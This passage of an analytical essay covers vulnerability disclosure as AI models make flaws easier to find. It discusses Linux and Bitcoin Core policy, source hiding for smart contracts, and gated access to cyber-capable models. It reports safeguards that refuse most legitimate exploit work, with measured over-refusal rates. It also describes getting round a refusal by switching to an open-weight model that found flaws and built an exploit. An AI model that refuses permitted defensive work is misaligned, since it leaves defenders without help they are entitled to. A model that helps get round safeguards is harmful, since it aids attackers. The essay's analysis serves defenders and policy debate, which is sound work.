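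A match between a description and its hash proves that Anthropic had written exactly that description by the time the hash appeared. The date can be confirmed independently only if somebody saved a copy of the ledger at that time. The hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real or that nobody else had found it earlier.

Project Zero reveals more early on than Anthropic's hashes do, because it names the vendor and the product, such as Apple's image-decoding software. Willis defended this in 2025 as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". That defence is weaker now that an attacker can set an agent to search the named product. But companies that build the product into their own also learn to expect a repair, which they can't learn from a hash.

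### Linux treats AI-found flaws as public

The Linux kernel's developers have gone furthest in giving up secrecy. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds proposed treating any security bug found by AI as public. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* quotes him calling such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret". According to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, the developer Willy Tarreau wrote the resulting documentation for Linux 7.1. The security team based the rule on duplicate reports, which often arrived on the same day.

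Reporters may announce publicly that they have a test that triggers the flaw, but they must still keep the test itself private and send it only to maintainers who ask for it. The Linux kernel documentation also gives a reason for openness unrelated to AI, which is that a small closed group is less likely to write the best repair because it can test fewer systems and may overlook legitimate uses of the code.

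Peisach (2026, *Documentation*) objected on the developers' mailing list that a flaw anyone *could* find is different from one that many people know about. Publishing a flaw tells everyone where to look. He cited Dirty Frag, which had its own website before it had a patch or a CVE record, and asked whether the kernel's rule could at least be temporary.

Valsorda thinks embargoes matter much less now, but he also thinks attackers probably face the same bottleneck as defenders in sorting real flaws from false ones. If an attacker's model has produced 1,000 candidate findings, a public report that maintainers take seriously shows the attacker which one deserves attention. Publication can therefore help attackers even when their own tools have already listed the flaw.

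Other projects are moving in the kernel's direction. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the maintainers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, which help computers find websites by name, among those who seem to agree. curl already handles its less severe flaws in public. But the Linux Foundation launched a shared disclosure process in June, called Akrites, that puts confidentiality first. OpenUK points out that this is in tension with open source's habit of working in public, and that vendors pay for the process.

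### Bitcoin Core separates easy flaws from hard ones

Bitcoin Core is the main program that computers in the Bitcoin network run. Its developers used to repair flaws quietly so that operators could update before attackers noticed. They explained a medium- or high-severity flaw only after the last affected version was no longer supported, about a year after the repair first appeared in a major release. Several flaws they repaired between 2017 and 2021 have CVE identifiers from 2024.

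In October 2026 the project added a separate procedure for flaws that are easy to find, such as those someone can find by giving a language model a simple request. According to AiSeek, the developers decide during triage whether a flaw belongs in this group. If it does, they copy the repair to every supported version and immediately issue a special release with an advisory that describes the flaw. They had not yet put any flaw in the group when CoinDesk reported the change.

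Antoine Poinsot, a Bitcoin Core developer, said that duplicate reports of the same flaws had become more common. He attributed this partly to language models, which also make it easier to notice a quiet repair. He acknowledged that repairs released in a hurry would get less testing. Another developer, Antoine Riard, wanted to keep the option of releasing a repair without an advisory. Poinsot replied that an alert with no explanation could cause panic and lead people to update hastily even if the flaw didn't affect them.

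In late July, about three months before the change, 16 developers in a volunteer group called the Bitcoin Red Team ran AI models on 390 Bitcoin-related projects in about a day. They logged 4,962 findings and rated 85 of them critical. AiSeek presents these scans, along with the Coldcard theft, as background to the new policy. Poinsot's stated reason is the repeated reports, so the scans are better evidence of why the developers were worried than of why they acted.

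The 16 developers can't have carefully checked all 4,962 findings in that time. Even working 24 hours without a break, they would have had less than five minutes per finding, and a maintainer usually needs far longer just to understand a report. The total is best read as a count of candidate findings. The Red Team assigned the 85 critical ratings itself, and maintainers could lower many of them after review.

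Judging each flaw separately is more sensible in principle than the kernel's rule, which treats a flaw that a cheap public model finds in minutes the same as one that took an expensive search. But developers can misjudge how easy a flaw is to find once they know where it is. They could check their judgment by running several widely available models on the old code without a hint. If most of the models found the flaw, further secrecy would gain little. If none did, that would be weaker evidence that the flaw is hard to find, since an attacker might have better instructions or more patience.

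### Whether a rumour is enough

Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains software written in the programming language OCaml, argues in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) that even a vague public clue can now undo an embargo. He describes repairing a flaw in cohttp, a library for web software, that somebody had found using Claude Fable. The report reached him privately through the trading firm Jane Street.

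Before studying the proposed repair, he pointed an agent at the affected code and told it roughly what type of problem to look for. Fable refused on security grounds, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, found several related flaws. His agent then built an exploit for a test server on his own machine in under a minute. When he opened his repair for public review, which normally takes a few days, his website began receiving matching attack attempts within about ten minutes.

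Embargoes depend on attackers being able to do little without the details of a flaw. Madhavapeddy thinks that attackers now need only a hint about where to look, and that such hints leak easily, through an odd code change or a question on a mailing list. He cites an experiment from about two years earlier in which a GPT-4 agent tried to exploit 15 known flaws. It exploited 13 (87%) when given the CVE description and one (7%) without it. Schneier relayed the argument in September in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026).

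The evidence is suggestive, but it comes mostly from one library. The attack attempts followed a public repair, which reveals far more than a rumour. Automated scanners also try old types of attack on websites all the time, so Madhavapeddy would need to compare these attempts with his earlier logs to show that the repair had prompted them. His own test comes closer to a rumour, although he already knew which code to search. A CVE description, as in the GPT-4 experiment, is also a fairly precise clue. These cases show that a good hint makes an agent's search much easier, but not how vague a hint can be and still help.

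#### People who update slowly

Releasing a repair sooner and explaining it at once helps people who update promptly but exposes those who don't to more attackers. The organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully. Under Project Zero's planned 30-day limit, many such organisations would still be unprotected when the details came out, even if the vendor shipped its repair on the first day.

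Silvanovich wants vendors to deliver updates faster or protect users in other ways while they wait. That is easier for Google with Chrome than for Madhavapeddy, who doesn't control the products that include his library.

How much the extra secrecy helps users who are slow to update depends on how hard the flaw is to exploit. Silvanovich assumes that attackers need no time to turn a patch into an attack, which she calls a reasonable but imperfect model. It fits a simple flaw in a web library quite well, but it fitted Chrome's V8 engine less well in May 2026, when generally available models almost never built a working exploit even if given the patch. Withholding the details for a few weeks may still delay some attackers on targets like V8.

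Short deadlines also depend on somebody being ready to respond. The security company Wiz used AI to find a flaw in PHP, the language behind many websites, and showed that it let an outsider with no account run code on sites using WordPress or Drupal. In the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces, Wiz reported the flaw on 24 August, the PHP team acknowledged the report on 21 September, and the repair came out on 21 October. A 30-day deadline would have made the details public two days after the PHP team first responded and four weeks before a repair was available. But the timeline is also a good argument for more pressure, because the PHP team took 28 days to acknowledge the report, and others could have found the flaw with similar tools in that time.

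### Hiding the source code

Some developers hide their code to make flaws harder to find. Cal.com, a calendar service with nearly 1,000 outside contributors, stopped publishing its source code in 2026 and gave AI as the reason, according to Corbridge in *Update #47*. Attackers can't read the new code, but they can search copies of the old code for flaws that are still in the service. Volunteers who might have reported flaws in the new code can't read it either.

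A smart contract can't be hidden as completely, because its bytecode is always public. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis traced $36.7 million of losses over six months to four contracts whose developers had not published the source. The attackers worked from decompiled bytecode. About $26 million was taken in a single theft from the project Truebit. BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* reports that the Truebit attacker had robbed a smaller project twelve days earlier and had been searching contracts with and without published source.

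These thefts show that hiding the source doesn't make a contract safe, but we can't tell whether it makes a contract less safe without knowing how much money such contracts hold. MetaTrader's *Crypto Hackers Drain Over $36M From Protocols Using Unverified Contracts* compares the $36.7 million with total thefts of more than $1 billion over the same six months, a share of less than 4%. If these contracts held a smaller share of the money at risk than that, they did worse than average. Chainalysis describes how attackers could give decompiled code to an AI model, but that isn't evidence that these attackers did so.

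Hiding source code also discourages honest researchers from looking for flaws. Many bug bounties exclude contracts without published source, so a flaw can go unnoticed for years. Chainalysis advises projects to publish all their code and extend their bounties to cover it.

The August 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, who disguised contracts by spreading them over several addresses, allows a more direct comparison. On 341 contracts with a simple structure, all of which thieves had attacked in the past, the researchers measured how often an agent fully identified the flaw:

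| Model | Source published normally | Source hidden | Source published but disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 32.0% | 13.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.2% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.4% | 7.3% | 3.2% |

Hiding the source code roughly halved Claude Opus 4.8's success rate and cut GPT-5.5's by two thirds. Disguising the code reduced success more than hiding it, even though anyone could still read it. The models also did worse on disguised code than on hidden code in another 46 contracts with a more complicated structure, but the differences were small enough to be chance.

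The protection is limited. GLM 5.2 still identified at least part of the flaw in 100 of the 341 disguised contracts. Each model had only one attempt of up to 45 minutes per contract, while a thief can try again. Huang and colleagues found that the disguise still worked substantially when agents knew the method. However, their checking software can reconstruct the links between the addresses, so an attacker might write a similar program once and use it on every disguised contract. The disguise may be worth using to make mass searches more expensive, but it is a poor reason to leave a known flaw unrepaired.

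### Disclosing a flaw in a live contract

A researcher who finds a flaw in the Linux kernel can look up the maintainers and follow an established process. Smart contract owners are often anonymous, and a report sent to the wrong person could give a thief everything needed to take the money. A researcher who finds a flaw in a contract therefore has to establish who controls it before describing the flaw.

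Asking for help in public is dangerous too. For a dollar or two, a thief can have an agent check any contract that somebody hints is unsafe. Madhavapeddy's argument is stronger for contracts than for cohttp, because a contract's address lets an agent find the exact code and see how much money is at stake.

Disclosure deadlines also lose their purpose when nobody can change the code. Project Zero's deadline puts pressure on vendors because they can prevent harm by shipping a patch in time. The developers of an unchangeable contract can't patch it, and publishing the details on day 30 would help thieves take whatever money remained. Secrecy is risky too, because new users may keep depositing money and someone else may find the flaw, as happened with both flaws in the sweep of 2,849 contracts.

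Even if developers can upgrade the contract, the public upgrade may reveal the flaw and endanger other projects that copied the code. Ideally, the researcher would find those projects and warn their owners before the upgrade, though this risks a leak.

A researcher who moves money out of a flawed contract to protect it, without the owners' permission, takes the same steps on the blockchain as a thief and may have trouble proving good intentions afterwards. Projects could help by naming in advance a person to contact and the conditions under which a researcher may carry out a rescue. They could also agree to publish details of the flaw once little money remains in the contract and its known copies, instead of after a fixed number of days.

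## Whether restricting the strongest models helps defenders

Disclosure rules limit who knows about a flaw once somebody has found it. AI companies also limit who can search with their strongest models. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it planned to let chosen organisations find and repair flaws with Mythos Preview first. It would offer models of that strength to everyone once it had safeguards that reliably blocked misuse. The plan helps defenders if three premises hold:

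1. Rivals lag, so attackers can't get a comparable model without safeguards during the head start.
2. The chosen partners cover the software that matters.
3. The head start lasts long enough for partners to repair the flaws and for users to install the repairs.

### Who got access in 2026

At launch, Anthropic named twelve organisations, including itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. In June it admitted about 150 more from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these could affect more than 100 million people. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had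 also joined.

Anthropic wrote in the same June post that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model that anyone could use (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic said it had been improving its safeguards for months and now considered them robust enough. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards can block a risky security request or pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

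The US government then issued an export control directive that suspended all access to both models, including for defenders. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for three tiers of access, all of which include Mythos models. Glasswing's members are moving to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

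| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Checking flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attack tests and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure | Organisations | Up to 25 | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

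Individuals must show a government photo ID. Organisations must confirm that they have security measures such as multi-factor authentication. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to look for misuse. A testing firm can support its application for the Red Team tier with one piece of evidence, such as a recent credit on a CVE record. A smaller firm without such evidence needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work.

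OpenAI admitted individuals early. It started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for high-impact cybersecurity research* (2026), and began expanding it to thousands of people and hundreds of teams in April, as TestingCatalog reported. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers, both open to applications from individuals. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security, which also help build exploits.

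In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public. It is the first model the company rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that ordinary users get the model with safeguards. A small group of testers got its advanced security abilities first.

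OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) also promised $1 billion in support, which the company aims to use up within six months. Utilities, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers have priority. The money covers model access, training, technical help and partnerships, so it won't pay for a maintainer to hire another developer.

### Whether rivals lagged

Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Glasswing began, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* ranks both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI has seen. But GPT-5.5 was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits for Chrome, and its safeguards blocked such work for the public. By September, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *Path to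 Astra* (2026). OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it also tested Astra on 20 newer flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Fable 5 and Astra both arrived sooner than the six to twelve months Anthropic's researchers had forecast in May, but with safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with requests designed to get past safeguards, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra didn't refuse the other 8.5%, but that isn't the share of attacks that would succeed, because OpenAI also screens requests with separate software and watches for misuse.

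The head start depends more on when attackers can get such a model without effective safeguards, which in practice means one with open weights. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, seven months after Glasswing's launch and at the early end of the forecast. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot had removed hacking data before releasing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, though it may not have matched it at building exploits.

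How far open models lag behind closed ones varies with the skill tested. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short security tasks and by nearly seven on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of several tests and gives a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that at the end of 2025 no publicly tested model could solve any task on one demanding benchmark. Closed models solved their first tasks early in 2026, and Kimi K3 did so by the summer. The best closed models remain clearly more reliable over long operations.

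Price may matter to attackers as much as these months do. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thief who expects most searches to fail could reasonably choose the weaker model.

#### AISLE's test of small models

AISLE, the company that found the OpenSSL flaws, questioned whether Anthropic had much of a lead in finding flaws. It gave small, cheap models, some with open weights, the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). The Decoder quotes AISLE's Fort arguing that "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere" will find more bugs than a brilliant one who has to guess where to look.

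But AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* states that its researchers isolated the relevant code before these models analysed it, and that the test did not cover searches of whole projects. AISLE answers that a well-designed scaffold would isolate this code. A scaffold can split a program into pieces, but the model must then recognise that nearly all of them are harmless.

A commenter in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed out that the small models had identified real flaws in 18 of 18 trials but had also raised false alarms in 12 of 18. At those rates, a search of the imaginary program with 10,000 functions and 20 flaws would find all 20 flaws and raise about 6,650 false alarms, a precision of 0.3%. Eighteen trials are too few to make that number reliable, and the code AISLE chose may look more suspicious than most. Still, separating the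 real findings from the false ones would take a much better model or a lot of time.

AISLE found six curl flaws that Mythos had missed. This is better evidence that outsiders can compete at finding flaws, though it doesn't show how small a model would suffice. AISLE sells its own search system, so it benefits if customers believe the scaffold matters more than the model. It also left open the possibility that Mythos was better at building exploits.

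### Whether the partners cover the software that matters

The second premise is largely true for the software people use most, because Glasswing's launch partners make or support most of the world's main operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic searched hundreds of open-source projects itself. But Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 members are at most 0.1% of that number, and the 2,000 organisations and workspaces that OpenAI had approved by September are at most 1%. These percentages understate how much software is covered, because a few companies' code runs almost everywhere, but the two programmes still leave out most of the people who must repair the rest.

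Some important software still had critical flaws long after the launch. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a run of disclosures in late October, including ones for PHP and the coding platform GitLab, led people to speak of a "Black October". Almost anyone would consider PHP important, so either nobody with early access had searched it thoroughly, or those who had searched it missed the flaw.

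Restricting the strongest models to give defenders a head start works least well for smart contracts. None of the partners Anthropic named at launch is a DeFi project, and a head start is of little use for a contract that nobody can change.

### Whether the lead is long enough

The head start from Glasswing's launch to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights is about seven months, or 210 days. If a maintainer takes the full 90 days that Anthropic allows before disclosure, and organisations then need 43 days to install the patch, the median in Verizon's data, half of them will have installed it 133 days after the report. Someone would have to report the flaw in the first 77 days, by about 23 June, for the head start to protect even that half. The 150 organisations that Anthropic admitted on 2 June had three weeks left to do so, and they first had to meet its security requirements.

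Some vendors repair flaws much faster. Mozilla had repaired its first large batch by the end of April, and browsers update themselves, so the head start was long enough to remove hundreds of flaws from Firefox before attackers could download a comparable model. The head start was too short for open-source projects in general, since Anthropic knew of repairs for only 12% of its reports by November. In June, CyberScoop cited a warning from three security organisations that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

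The companies keep releasing stronger models to approved users first, so defenders get a head start each time. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind, defenders have about half a year to repair the vulnerabilities each new model finds. A project that can finish its repairs in that time benefits from every restricted release. If its backlog keeps growing, it will fall further behind, but it will still have more time than an immediate public release would allow.

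No one knows how many attacks the first head start prevented. Researchers could get closer to an answer by running Kimi K3.1 Pro on the versions of the partners' software in use in April. If it found many serious flaws that the partners had repaired by November, the early access had protected users from attackers with that model. If most of the flaws it found were still open in November, the partners had wasted much of the head start. If it found hardly any serious flaws, the restriction had guarded against a danger that did not yet exist.

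### Who is left out, and who decides

Glasswing began mostly with large organisations. Maintainers could apply for access through a separate open-source programme, but the launch announcement offered nothing similar for independent researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since widened access. Individuals can now use Mythos models in Anthropic's Defense tier. In Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits, experts check findings and help write fixes. ITPro lists curl and Python among its first participants. OpenAI reports 41 projects under review and $17 million in credits and direct support for open source.

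The restrictions still exclude some defenders. An independent researcher can't get Anthropic's help developing an exploit, even though a working exploit may be the only way to convince a sceptical vendor that a flaw is serious. Many smart contracts have anonymous developers, who would have to show Anthropic their passports to get access.

The safeguards also refuse legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced work such as exploit development:

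| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Approval for Daybreak Blue makes almost no difference to this kind of work. OpenAI intends that tier for tasks such as reviewing code and checking patches, which the test didn't cover, so the 2.0% doesn't show that Blue is useless. But a defender who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable will usually have to apply for Red.

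Anthropic replies that Fable 5 falls back to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions. It says it deliberately made the safeguards cautious and plans to reduce the errors. But the 5% figure covers all sessions, most of which have nothing to do with security. If security work made up 5% of sessions, the safeguards could interrupt nearly all of it without exceeding Anthropic's figure.

The companies also offer to verify users, and approval can be quick. Claude blocked a researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) in the morning, and the researcher had approval that afternoon. Anthropic warns that approved users may still meet refusals. When Fable refused to help Anil Madhavapeddy with his own library, he switched to DeepSeek. An attacker can do the same, so a refusal holds back attackers and defenders only to the extent that the open model is weaker.

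The third objection concerns who decides which defenders can use the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that these two companies now help make that decision. They also sell the tools, and competing security firms depend on their approval. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name the first organisations to get Astra's advanced abilities, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it had chosen the organisations that most needed them or its best customers.

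Anthropic has met part of this objection by publishing its criteria and letting rejected applicants try again after seven days. OpenAI has promised Daybreak Blue to every verified government body, which leaves it less room for favouritism. The US government helps review Specialized applications, which provides an outside check, but the export controls showed that a government can cut off defenders along with everyone else. Anthropic suggested when it launched Glasswing that an independent body with members from companies and the public sector might eventually run such work, but under its October rules it still makes the decisions on the two lower tiers itself.
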